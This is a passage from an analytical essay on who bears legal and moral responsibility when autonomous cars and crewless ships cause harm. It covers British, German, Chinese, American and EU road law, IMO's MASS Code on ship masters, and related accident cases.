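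This result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that juries will absolve manufacturers, although one verdict can't refute it. The driver received twice Tesla's share of the blame, which is consistent with the direction of the experimental results. But he was not a "moral crumple zone" in Elish's full sense, because blaming him did not protect the technology.

Several differences from Tempe may explain why. A civil jury can divide fault, whereas the Arizona court could only convict the operator or acquit her. Uber settled early with the family, so no jury heard their case against it. The Florida jurors also heard evidence from both sides and reached their verdict more than six years after the crash, while the first reports from Tempe relied on a video and a police chief's impression. Elish's comparison with the Therac-25 suggests that such a delay helps the operator.

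A verdict in percentages has a drawback, since the shares must add up to 100. That makes sense for dividing a bill, but moral blame needn't work this way. A driver can be wholly to blame for looking away while a company is wholly to blame for selling a system that encourages him to. In the experiments by Beckers and colleagues, participants rated each actor separately and could have given both the driver and the manufacturer 100. They still rated the manufacturer far below the driver, so a fixed total can't be the reason for the gap.

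### The sea: HMNZS *Manawanui*

The New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran aground on a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 while mapping the seabed. It caught fire and sank the next day, but all 75 people aboard survived. The ship had officers on the bridge and an ordinary autopilot, and no software was choosing its route.

The navy's court of inquiry found that the crew had tried to turn the ship away from land and, when it didn't respond, thought its thrusters had failed. The autopilot was still engaged and was holding the ship on course for the reef. The inquiry named a series of human errors as the direct cause of the accident, because nobody had disengaged the autopilot. The head of the navy said the person in control should have checked the panel that showed whether the autopilot was on. The full report, published in 2025, also criticised the navy's training, planning and risk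 management.

As with Flight 447, the automation had worked as designed, which left the people on the bridge as the obvious explanation. But they had far more control than Elish's operators, because an autopilot is easy to switch off once someone realises it is on. It is harder to explain why several trained people didn't realise it. They may have been poorly trained, or the display may have been easy to overlook, in which case whoever designed or bought the bridge equipment would share some of the responsibility. The inquiry's criticism of the navy at least moved attention beyond the person at the controls.

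Crewless vessels are few and mostly small, and no official inquiry of similar depth into an accident with one seems to have been published. The *Manawanui* is an imperfect substitute because her officers could feel that the ship wasn't turning and see the reef ahead, and investigators could question everyone who had been on the bridge. A remote operator would have had only her screens. If she was watching several ships, the recording from her workstation might show her looking at another ship when the alarm sounded, much as the video from Tempe showed the operator looking down. Investigators would also need the staffing records to find out whether she had neglected her job or her employer had given her more ships than anyone could watch.

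## How does road law move responsibility from drivers to companies?

Several countries are rewriting their statutes for self-driving cars. A statute can settle who is responsible for an accident before it happens, whereas juries and courts of inquiry divide blame afterwards.

Under the old rule, the driver is responsible for the driving and the manufacturer for defects. According to the National Law Review's summary of American law, an injured person who blames the driver has to prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their loss. English law is similar. Such claims are fairly cheap to bring, because judges know how a careful driver behaves, and the driver's insurer usually pays. A claim against the manufacturer, for instance over failed brakes, is more expensive because it needs evidence from engineers.

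Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that motor insurance traditionally covers damage that is the driver's fault. This rule works badly when software drives. If a car hits a cyclist while steering itself, and its owner was reading as the manufacturer allows, the owner has done nothing wrong. The cyclist would have to sue the manufacturer and prove a defect in software that only the manufacturer can readily inspect. If she has a broken leg, her experts' fees could exceed her compensation.

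### Britain: the insurer pays first

The liability rules in Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* came into force in April 2021. Under these rules, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries and for most damage to other people's property. A claimant only has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The owner can also claim for their own injuries, whereas ordinary third-party cover doesn't pay for a driver's injuries in a crash caused by their own carelessness.

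If the cyclist had no lights, she gets less compensation. The court has to weigh her carelessness against the car's behaviour. Because a machine can't be careless, under the Act the court treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. If her injuries are worth £80,000 and the court puts a quarter of the responsibility on her, the insurer pays £60,000.

The owner gets nothing for her own injuries if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it shouldn't have. Her policy may also exclude her injuries if she made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update she should have known was critical to safety. In those software cases, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

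Once the insurer has paid, it can claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. Two companies that can both afford experts then argue about defects. But the insurer has to prove what the cyclist would have had to prove, and if it fails, it bears the loss and will try to recover it through premiums. A taxi company pays the premiums for its fleet, whereas the owner of a private car pays them for that car. The 2018 Act therefore only sometimes moves the cost to the company behind the software. For private cars, it comes close to the compulsory insurance that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed.

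### Why a safety driver can make compensation harder

The 2018 Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as capable of safely driving themselves, and only while they are in a mode in which no individual controls them or needs to monitor them. In London's robotaxis, a safety driver monitors the car and remains legally responsible for the journey, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*. Anthony Gold Solicitors think this could exclude the insurer's automatic duty to pay in most cases, although this depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not just on whether a safety driver is present.

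A claimant could argue that the taxi's software doesn't need watching and that the driver is an extra precaution. She would then have to explain why the taxi's licence requires a driver, and she would still lose if the car wasn't on the government's list. Cars in Britain's separate pilot scheme for driverless services must be on that list, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

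Under these rules, having a safety driver can make it harder for an injured person to get compensation, even though the driver may well make a collision less likely. Suppose a supervised taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, and its safety driver had one second to react. If a court decides that no careful driver could have stopped the car, the cyclist's claim against the driver fails, and she has to prove that the software was defective or that someone else was negligent. If the taxi had made the same turn with an empty driver's seat under the pilot scheme, the insurer would have had to pay her.

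### Britain: who answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates new legal roles to settle who has committed an offence when a car runs a red light by itself, a question that compensation doesn't answer.

| Role | Who holds it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that answers for the vehicle's self-driving, probably its manufacturer or software developer | Ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally |
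| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | The company overseeing journeys on which nobody aboard has to be ready to drive | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |
| User-in-charge | The person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't controlling it | A driver's duties, except for the way the vehicle drives |

A car with a user-in-charge corresponds roughly to level 3, and a car without one to levels 4 and 5, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

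Under the 2024 Act, a car that runs a red light while driving itself "commits a traffic infraction" if a human in control would have committed an offence by doing the same. The government can then order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate the road users affected, or pay a penalty, and it may link the maximum penalty to the company's turnover. The government can't make these orders if the infraction was wholly due to the licensed operator's failure to meet its own obligations. The orders are civil sanctions, and the Act doesn't make a company guilty of a crime merely because its authorised car drove badly.

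The crimes it does create for these companies mainly concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its vehicles, or fails to provide such information when required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consented to the original offence, or connived in it, is also guilty.

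These offences partly avoid the difficulty that prosecutors faced after the death in Tempe. Prosecutors don't have to find a guilty mind in a series of corporate decisions, because the company has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions against giving false information or withholding it. But the offences apply only to companies that mislead the government or withhold information from it, so a company that openly reported cutting its safety staff by half would not commit one of these offences.

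### When a transition demand ends the driver's immunity

The user-in-charge can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding. She still has to be fit and qualified to drive, so she can't be drunk while the car takes her home. Her immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if she chooses to leave the car where it is illegally parked. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

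The immunity can continue for a moment after she takes over. Suppose the software steers into the oncoming lane, she grabs the wheel, and the car hits another vehicle a second later. She isn't guilty if the collision resulted from what the software did and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in that second.

A transition demand, the request to take over, gives her a limited time to respond. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, but the period should be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that time, and sound or show another alert when it ends. Her immunity ends at that point, whether or not she has taken control. But if the car fails to deal safely with her lack of response, she isn't liable for what results.

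Suppose the period is ten seconds and she has fallen asleep:

| Time after the demand | What the car does | Is she guilty of the driving offence? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Runs a red light | No, because the period hasn't ended |
| 13 seconds | Stops as safely as it can, but where stopping is illegal | Probably |
| 13 seconds | Swerves into the next lane and hits a van | No, if the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |

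A demand that the user-in-charge take control can end their immunity only if it meets the authorisation requirements. Those requirements should ensure that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, so a deaf user who got only a chime would have a good defence.

She has to prove she was the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition period had expired. If she argues instead that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, she'll probably depend on data from the car. The Act allows the government to make companies share data, including with insurers, but the government has not yet made the detailed rules.

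It may not matter much to an injured cyclist who was in control, because the car's insurer will usually have to pay whether the software or a careless owner caused the crash. It matters more to an owner who is hurt. If the car was driving itself, she can normally claim from her own insurer. If she had taken over, she can't claim under the 2018 Act for injuries caused by her own mistake. She therefore has a reason to say that the car was driving, and the insurer has a reason to dispute it.

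On 12 June 2026, neither the immunity nor the Act's rules on authorising vehicles and licensing operators were in force. The government aims to bring them into force in the second half of 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, and that from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a car in Britain as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it. A further consultation on the wider framework was still awaited on 24 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

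The 2024 Act will also make it simpler to decide when an insurer must pay. A car will count as driving itself whenever an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, so nobody will have to argue after a crash about whether it needed monitoring. The insurer's duty will still cover someone hit by a supervised taxi only if the taxi is an authorised vehicle.

### Germany and China

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows driverless cars in approved areas but requires a "technical supervisor" for each. This person, usually in a control centre, can switch off the car's driving function and approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it is stuck. She mainly has to respond to the car's alerts rather than watch it continuously, so her job is more achievable than the safety driver's, and it should be harder to blame her for a collision that was over in a second.

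The law changed less about compensation, because the registered keeper of a car in Germany was already strictly liable for the harm it causes, whoever was driving. The keeper of a private car is usually its owner, while the keeper of a robotaxi is likely to be a company, which then has to pay even if no one proves a defect. Germany could therefore move much of the cost to companies without creating a new kind of liability.

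China may go further than Britain in making carmakers responsible for level 3 cars. In August, Huang (2026) reported in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that Beijing seemed inclined to make the carmaker responsible for crashes and traffic violations while a level 3 system is active. In Britain, the user-in-charge's immunity from prosecution won't automatically make the manufacturer pay for a crash. If the Chinese draft becomes law, whether the driver or the carmaker pays could depend on when the system stopped being active, so a handover two seconds before impact could save the carmaker a great deal of money.

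### The United States: traffic rules change, state tort law remains

American police officers who saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator instead. A notice doesn't compensate anyone the car has injured, but the DMV considers these notices when it makes decisions about permits, so a company that collects many of them may have more to lose than a driver with a few tickets.

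Florida traffic law treats an automated driving system as the car's operator while it is engaged, even if a person is on board. This protects passengers from being treated as the driver, but it is less useful for deciding who should be held responsible, because software can't pay a fine or appear in court. The rule wouldn't have helped the driver in the Key Largo case, because the driver of a level 2 car is still its operator.

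No federal statute specifies who pays for a crash. Asche (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, expects courts to apply traditional product liability under state law. A claimant can argue that the software was badly designed, that a particular car had a faulty part, or that the company failed to warn people about the system's limits. Depending on the state, she may have to show that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its makers could have chosen a safer design. Proving that a safer design was possible usually requires experts, who may disagree about whether a change that prevented this crash would have caused others.

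Some scholars prefer a "reasonable computer driver" standard, under which a court would compare the software's driving with what can reasonably be expected of a driver. The claimant could then rely on what the car did and might not need to explain its code. No legislature had adopted this standard when the National Law Review described the debate in spring 2026, although some courts had imposed strict liability.

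Congress has concentrated on safety rules. A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 by 12 votes to 11, and in spring the bill was before the full Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and would override conflicting state bans. It would not create new liability rules, and manufacturers that comply with it could still be sued under state law, so an injured cyclist would have much the same claim as before if Congress passed the bill in that form.

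### The EU: when a court presumes a defect

The European Union still holds manufacturers liable for defects, but is making defects easier to prove through its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules, so two apparently identical cars could be subject to different rules for years.

Software now counts as a product, whether a company sells it separately or inside a car. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces after the sale, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the software is under its control. This matters because a car's software may change many times while someone owns it.

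A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if:

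- the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage; or
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, and there are separate, similar rules on causation.

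The family of the man with the parasol, whom a taxi's software mistook for a road sign, could find it difficult to prove a defect. If the taxi had mounted an otherwise empty pavement at noon and hit him, they could probably point to an obvious malfunction. Failing to recognise him against a low sun is less obviously a malfunction, since even a very safe car may occasionally miss someone. His family would more likely have to rely on technical complexity and use the taxi's logs to show that a defect was likely.

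The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the software. Member states may choose not to allow this defence. Where they allow it, the company must show that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that its own tests missed it. The company could therefore have to pay even if its engineers were morally blameless.

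### Is the company the right party to pay?

The main argument for making companies pay is that they can reduce the risk. Suppose a software error injures ten people a year, at a total cost of £5 million, and correcting it would cost £2 million. If the company pays for the injuries, correcting the error saves it money within five months. Passengers and private owners couldn't correct the error even if they had to pay for the injuries.

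This argument has limits. If the correction in the same calculation cost £50 million, a manufacturer that looked only at compensation might keep paying for the injuries instead of making it. If the owners' insurers can't prove a defect, the manufacturer might pay only indirectly. Insurers could charge more to cover the models that crash most, which would give the manufacturer a reason to improve them, but a weaker one than paying directly.

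The incentives are worst at the boundary between level 2 and level 3. At level 3, a late takeover request or a slow response can expose both the manufacturer and the driver to claims. The National Law Review reports that some carmakers have retreated from level 3 because of this risk. They can sell much the same technology as a level 2 system and require the driver to watch it constantly, which people do badly. A law meant to move responsibility to companies may therefore encourage them to leave it with drivers. The Key Largo verdict shows that a level 2 manufacturer can still have to pay part of the damages, and Britain's marketing rules should make it harder to sell a level 2 car as self-driving. But the person at the wheel is still legally the driver and has no immunity if her attention wanders.

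Under the 2018 Act, an insurer could also compensate the dead man's family without anyone answering for his death or explaining why the software mistook him for a sign. A trial might have forced the company to explain, but it could also have taken years and left the family with nothing. The family can still sue the company, but they would have less reason to once the insurer had paid them. Prompt payment is probably worth the reduced chance of an explanation, as long as somebody else has the power and the duty to ask for one.

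Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of South Korea's road traffic authority, argued at a parliamentary seminar in August that investigators should ask what role, powers and duties each party had, and whether it fulfilled them, instead of who was driving. He would apply this to criminal responsibility too, so that the outcome alone would not decide who is guilty, according to Seol (2026) in *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*. The parties he lists include manufacturers, operators, safety managers, remote assistants and maintenance firms. The approach resembles Porter and colleagues' method of asking who was responsible for each step. It would be fairer to a safety driver who had one second to react, and it would prevent a company from treating its responsibility as settled once it has paid.

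It also depends on how well the duties are defined. Britain's information offences require companies to be honest with the government. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its software struggles to recognise pedestrians at dusk, and the government authorises the cars for use at dusk anyway. If a pedestrian then dies, the company has committed none of those offences, and the officials who accepted the risk owe the family as much of an explanation as the company does.

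## Why does a ship's master stay responsible with nobody aboard?

Under Britain's new law, the person in charge of an authorised self-driving car won't be guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. A ship's master has no such immunity. Paragraph 14.2.1.10 of IMO's MASS Code makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times" and in every mode of operation, even if she is in an office on another continent while software steers.

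Part of the explanation is legal. The Code supplements older treaties, and those treaties assume that every ship has a master.

### The master in the older treaties

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), every ship sails under the flag of a state, which must exercise effective control over it. Article 94 requires this flag state to put every ship "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. The article doesn't specify where the master has to be, so a state can argue that it complies if a qualified master commands the ship from land, but it probably couldn't comply with no master at all.

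The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) gives the master power as well as duties. She must ensure that the voyage has been properly planned before the ship leaves. Under regulation 34-1 of chapter V, nobody may prevent her from taking a decision that, in her professional judgment, is necessary to protect lives at sea and the marine environment. If she decides to wait in port until a storm has passed, neither the shipowner nor the charterer may overrule her, even if the delay costs the charterer $40,000 a day. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, similarly gives her "overriding authority" over decisions about safety and pollution.

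The master's qualifications come from a third treaty, the 1978 convention on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers (STCW). Under STCW, states issue certificates to seafarers who meet requirements for sea service, age, medical fitness, training and examinations. An officer in charge of a navigational watch must be physically on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. The MASS Code allows a flag state to treat a remote operations centre (ROC) as such a place, so an office in Bergen can legally count as directly associated with the bridge of a ship off Brazil. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those under STCW, plus training in remote operation. When they renew their certificates, a flag state may accept remote work in place of sea service. Someone could therefore remain a qualified master for years without going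 to sea, and their practical skills might fade.

IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records that the group had agreed in April 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, but that the master might not need to be on board. A year later, one delegation objected that the ISM Code's wording implied a master on the ship. The group then agreed that a master can delegate tasks but not overriding responsibility.

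Treaties sometimes transfer the master's duties to someone else. The same report lists a SOLAS rule that requires the master to report dangerous goods lost overboard. If the crew has abandoned the ship, the company operating it takes over that duty as far as it can. States could have extended this approach to ships that never had a crew and made the operating company responsible for everything.

One good reason to keep the master responsible is that a coastguard officer who calls about a drifting ship at night needs to reach one person who can decide at once, without asking the commercial department. Masters' representatives seem to have wanted the rule too. A draft in the Council of the European Union's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) lists the international federation of shipmasters' associations among its co-sponsors. It makes the master responsible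 in every mode of operation, in nearly the words that IMO later adopted. The federation may have reasoned that a master who stopped being responsible would soon lose her authority, and perhaps her job.

### What the Code expects of her

The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" rather than "must". These are the main ones on command:

| Paragraph | Provision |
|---|---|
| 8.7.2 | Crew and remote operators who manage the ship can always take over its autonomous functions |
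| 8.7.3 | A human master is responsible in every mode and has the means to intervene when necessary |
| 8.7.4 | Whoever takes control has "ample time" and "sufficient information" to do so |
| 14.2.1.11 and .12 | The master may work from a ROC, but should be aboard if anyone else is |
| 14.2.1.13 and .14 | Several masters may share a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time |
| 14.2.1.15 | A new master has time to understand the ship's situation before taking command |
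| 16.4.1.1 | Navigation software uses or changes a voyage plan only with the master's approval |
| 16.5 | An override gives immediate control from any place where someone can control navigation |

The master should be aboard if anyone else is. This rule protects people who would otherwise be alone with a machine if the data link failed. One suggestion in the working group was that a qualified person on board could act as master until the connection returned. IMO chose a simpler rule, and under the Code the captain should be the last to leave. That is awkward for the Norwegian project described earlier, whose partners hope to move the navigator ashore and then the captain.

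Read literally, the rule also applies to short visits. If a harbour pilot boards a crewless ship to guide it into port, or a technician boards to replace a camera, the master should be on board too. The Code's definition of "third parties" mentions both pilots and maintenance staff, so its drafters knew such people would come aboard. The paragraph contains no exception for them, though a flag state might reasonably make one.

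On an ordinary ship, the master is in command even when she is asleep, and the officer on watch wakes her if necessary. A company with a ROC can instead pass command from one master to the next at the end of each shift. If three masters work eight hours each, a 14-day ocean crossing has 41 handovers. Some participants in the working group thought that such frequent changes could make it hard for a master to exercise her authority, although ferry companies already work this way. If the ship grounds because of an error in the voyage plan, the master on duty is responsible, but another master may have approved the plan nine days earlier. Investigators would have to ask what that master checked and whether the later ones had any reason to check the plan again.

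The adopted Code limits each ship to one master at a time but has no rule on whether one person can be master of several ships at once. In 2023 the working group supported the idea in principle and left the conditions for later. The 2025 draft proposed postponing the question until states had experience with the voluntary Code, since IMO hadn't discussed it in detail. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate manning document for each ship and an overall plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state concerned must approve the plan. A flag state could use these documents to refuse an arrangement that gave one master too many ships, but it would have to decide the limit itself.

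The master makes a real decision when she approves the voyage plan, because she must do so before the ship moves and has time to think. Changes during the voyage also require her approval, and the navigation system should alert her if conditions make it necessary to depart from the plan. But the system may deviate from the route within predefined limits, and it may have to avoid another ship before she can study the situation. She therefore has the most control over where the ship goes and the least over what it does in a sudden encounter.

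### Responsible for what the software decided

The Code classes equipment as autonomous if it can make decisions without human intervention. The master is responsible for the ship even while such equipment is steering it, so she answers for the equipment's decisions.

A master can stay responsible for a ship with nobody aboard, without contradiction, if "responsible" refers to the master's role. Masters have always been responsible for ships while other people steered them. A master who goes to bed after giving the night officer clear orders is still in command. If the officer then falls asleep and the ship runs aground, people can blame the officer, and they may decide that the master did nothing wrong. Software can't take any of the blame. If it misses a fishing boat, the master may be the only person in the chain of command whom the public can name.

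The Code could make her position worse. Under paragraph 8.7.2, she should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. Nobody can meet that standard if the system doesn't detect a boat until 30 seconds before impact. She should also receive alerts at all times and have an override that works immediately. These provisions are meant to give her control, but after an accident a prosecutor could cite them to argue that she had the alert and the override and did nothing, and the better her equipment looked on paper, the weaker her defence would sound. She would then be in the moral crumple zone described earlier.

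Defenders of the Code can point out that it also gives duties to other people. Under paragraph 10.5, organisations that develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms to ensure accountability for it, and auditors should be able to trace the software to them. The manning rules call for enough people to run the ship safely, respond to emergencies and get proper rest. The operating company should document how it divides tasks between itself, the ship and the ROC. Its safety management should also consider the emotional pressure and stress on those involved.

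These duties can change who seems to be at fault. Suppose a crewless cargo ship sinks a fishing boat at night while its master is on duty in a ROC:

| What happened | Relevant provision | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounded 12 minutes before, and she ignored it to watch a film | Means to intervene (8.7.3) | The master |
| The only alarm sounded 20 seconds before | Ample time (8.7.4) | Whoever designed or approved the alarm |
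| An alarm sounded 12 minutes before, but she was dealing with a fire on another ship | Enough staff for emergencies (14.2.1.3) | The company, and perhaps the flag state that approved the manning |
| No alarm sounded, because the software never detected the boat | Accountability for software (10.5) | The developer, if it could have prevented the error; otherwise perhaps nobody |

The master is clearly at fault only in the first row of the table, which makes the case against the Code look weaker. But she is "responsible for the safe operation" of the ship in all four rows, and the Code doesn't explain how her responsibility relates to everyone else's. Paragraph 10.5 doesn't create an offence or a right to compensation, or require the developer to name anyone. A prosecutor who wants a person to charge can find the master's name in the duty roster much more easily than they can identify an engineer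 who set an alarm threshold four years earlier.

The master's best protection may be the right to refuse to sail. If she finds that she has charge of more ships than she can watch, or that the alarms come too late, she can keep the ship in port, and under SOLAS the company may not stop her. But this protects her only if she can recognise the problem, and she can't inspect the software herself. If she keeps refusing to sail, the company may also give the next contract to somebody else.

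The 2025 draft would have helped her a little more. It included a sentence on not overburdening remote operators with too many systems and interfaces. The manning chapter that IMO adopted omits that sentence, although it calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive.

### What the shipowner pays for

A ship's master is responsible for the ship, but in most legal systems the shipowner is liable for harm caused by the negligence of the master and crew in their work. An injured person can also sue the master, but usually pursues the owner, who has insurance. The master must still serve any prison sentence herself, and she can lose her certificate.

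The kind of accident determines whether the claimant has to prove negligence. If a tanker spills oil, or another ship spills its fuel, international conventions generally make the owner pay even if nobody was careless. Britain's 2018 Act does much the same for people hit by a self-driving car, except that the insurer pays first. When ships collide, by contrast, countries that follow the 1910 Collision Convention make each ship's owner pay in proportion to that ship's fault, and if the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, the victims bear their own losses.

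If a crewless ship hits a rock and leaks fuel, the owner pays for the clean-up regardless of who was at fault. But if the ship sinks a fishing boat because its software failed to detect the boat, the victims' families may have to prove fault. They could argue that the owner maintained the cameras badly or employed too few operators. They might also argue that a software error counts as the ship's fault, but courts developed that idea when people made the decisions.

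The families' easiest argument may be that the master should have intervened. If a court agrees that she was negligent, the owner has to pay. The fault rule therefore gives people who need compensation a reason to blame her, even if they would rather blame the company. If owners had to pay for damage caused by autonomous functions without proof of fault, the families would not need a judgment against her to get their money.

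Owners can usually limit their total liability for an accident to a sum based on the ship's size. They lose this right only if they personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that it would probably result. Poor choices about software or staffing would rarely meet that standard. Families whose losses exceed the limit might sue the software developer, which generally can't use the shipowner's limit. They would have to prove that the software was defective or the developer negligent.

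The Code also allows an owner to hire a separate company to run the ROC. The master would then work for a contractor, and the owner might deny liability for her mistakes. Under the Code, the two companies' safety systems should be clearly linked, but that doesn't determine who pays. The contract between the companies may do so, but people on a fishing boat hit by the ship will not have seen it.

### Rescue by a ship without a crew

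A master who learns that people are in distress at sea must go to help them as fast as possible. UNCLOS limits this duty to what she can do without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Under SOLAS, if she can't help or considers it unreasonable to try, she must record her reasons in the log.

The master of a crewless ship can't refuse a rescue on the grounds that it would endanger the crew. But nobody is aboard to throw a rope, launch a boat or lift an unconscious person from the water. Marine Link, citing the ship-certification company DNV, reports that the IMO nevertheless decided that such ships should be able to help people in distress.

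Chapter 21 of the Code puts this into practice by calling for a rescue plan for each ship. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without help from a crew. Survivors who get aboard should have instructions, a way to talk to the ROC, and safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety. The chapter doesn't specify how they get aboard. A strong swimmer might manage a ladder, but someone who has spent an hour in cold water probably couldn't climb five metres up a ship's side. Sometimes the ship may be most useful as a shelter from the waves and a radio relay until a lifeboat or helicopter arrives.

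Under the rule about the master's location, she should be physically present when people are on board. This is a problem once the ship has rescued survivors, because she may be 3,000 miles away. A court would be unlikely to find that she should have left them in the water. Article IV of SOLAS suggests a sensible solution. It doesn't count shipwrecked people whom the master was obliged to take on board when determining which SOLAS provisions apply to the ship. The Code isn't part of SOLAS yet, but a flag state could interpret it the same way.

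The duty to rescue also falls on the master, even when other people control the means of rescue. The 1989 Salvage Convention requires every master to help people in danger of being lost at sea, and exempts the shipowner from liability if the master breaches that duty. This makes some sense when the master has a crew and a boat and can decide whether to use them. On a crewless ship, whether she can rescue anybody depends largely on what equipment the owner bought. If she writes in the log that she had no way of lifting people from the water, that is a good reason for her failure to rescue them, but the real cause may be the owner's decision not to buy a hoist. The flag state can refuse to certify a ship with an inadequate rescue plan, which is probably a better safeguard than blaming the master afterwards.

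### A control room in another country

A flag state can send an inspector aboard its ship, but it can't simply send one into an office in another country. Suppose a ship flies the Liberian flag, its ROC is in Norway, and the master on duty is a citizen of the Philippines. If the ship collides with another on the high seas, UNCLOS allows only Liberia or the Philippines to prosecute or discipline her over it. If that rule applies to masters ashore, Norway can't do either, even though she gave her orders in Norway and the recordings are there.

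Liberia would need Norway's cooperation to search that building or to make witnesses give evidence. Some delegations in the working group were concerned that the two states would need suitable arrangements for this. One pointed out that a ROC, unlike a ship, can't be regarded as an extension of the flag state's territory. Another warned that seafarers had already suffered from complicated jurisdictional arrangements. IMO's Legal Committee had found no specific legal obstacle to using the ISM Code as a model for overseeing ROCs, and the working group saw no need to discuss the concerns further.

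The MASS Code addresses part of the problem through certificates. A ROC needs one for every ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag state or an organisation the state recognises. If it operates ships under three flags, all three states have a say in how it works, and each can withdraw its certificates. Operators should also give their logs to the flag state and accident investigators on request. If a ROC doesn't cooperate, the flag state can therefore stop its ships from using it under the Code. This gives a business that wants to continue a strong reason to cooperate, but it won't produce a missing recording after a fatal collision. To obtain that recording, the flag state needs to have made an agreement with the host state before the accident.

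### From a voluntary code to a binding one

IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a mandatory one. At its December 2026 session, MSC 112, the Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group and develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which states try out the voluntary Code and collect evidence. According to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*, the committee had already drafted such a framework in May. As of November 2026, the committee had not yet held the December session or decided what evidence states should collect.

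The committee intends to develop the mandatory code in 2028, using the results of this phase, and to consider a new SOLAS chapter that would make the code binding. IMO expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, each flag state can decide whether to apply the voluntary Code and how strictly to interpret words such as "ample".

In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships, welcomes this interval. He thinks the industry should use it to establish what evidence would satisfy each provision and who is responsible for providing and accepting that evidence. Otherwise, he warns, operators, suppliers and regulators may each interpret the provisions in their own way.

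The most useful evidence about the master's position would come from ordinary voyages as well as accidents. Companies could record how long masters had to act after an alert, how often two ships needed the same master at once, and what the master didn't know after a handover. If masters regularly had only 40 seconds to understand an encounter, it would be hard to maintain that they could always take over.

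States could also agree in the binding code that a master who was fit, attentive and properly trained commits no offence if the system fails without giving her time to respond, much as Britain plans to protect the user-in-charge of a car. She would still command the ship and have to act once she knew of the danger. The voluntary Code contains no such protection, and even if the binding one did, each state would have to write it into its own criminal law.

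## Which ethical choices are made in the design?

Engineers decide in advance how close an autonomous car or ship may pass to people, how long it will wait for them and whose safety comes first. A ship's master who approves a voyage plan has little say in these choices, and a taxi passenger has none. Menon and Alexander (2018) point out in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that making these choices in advance may raise the standard the public expects. People forgive a driver who has half a second to react and swerves the wrong way, unless she was negligent, but an engineer who programs the same swerve has had months to think about it.

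### Trolley cases and the Moral Machine

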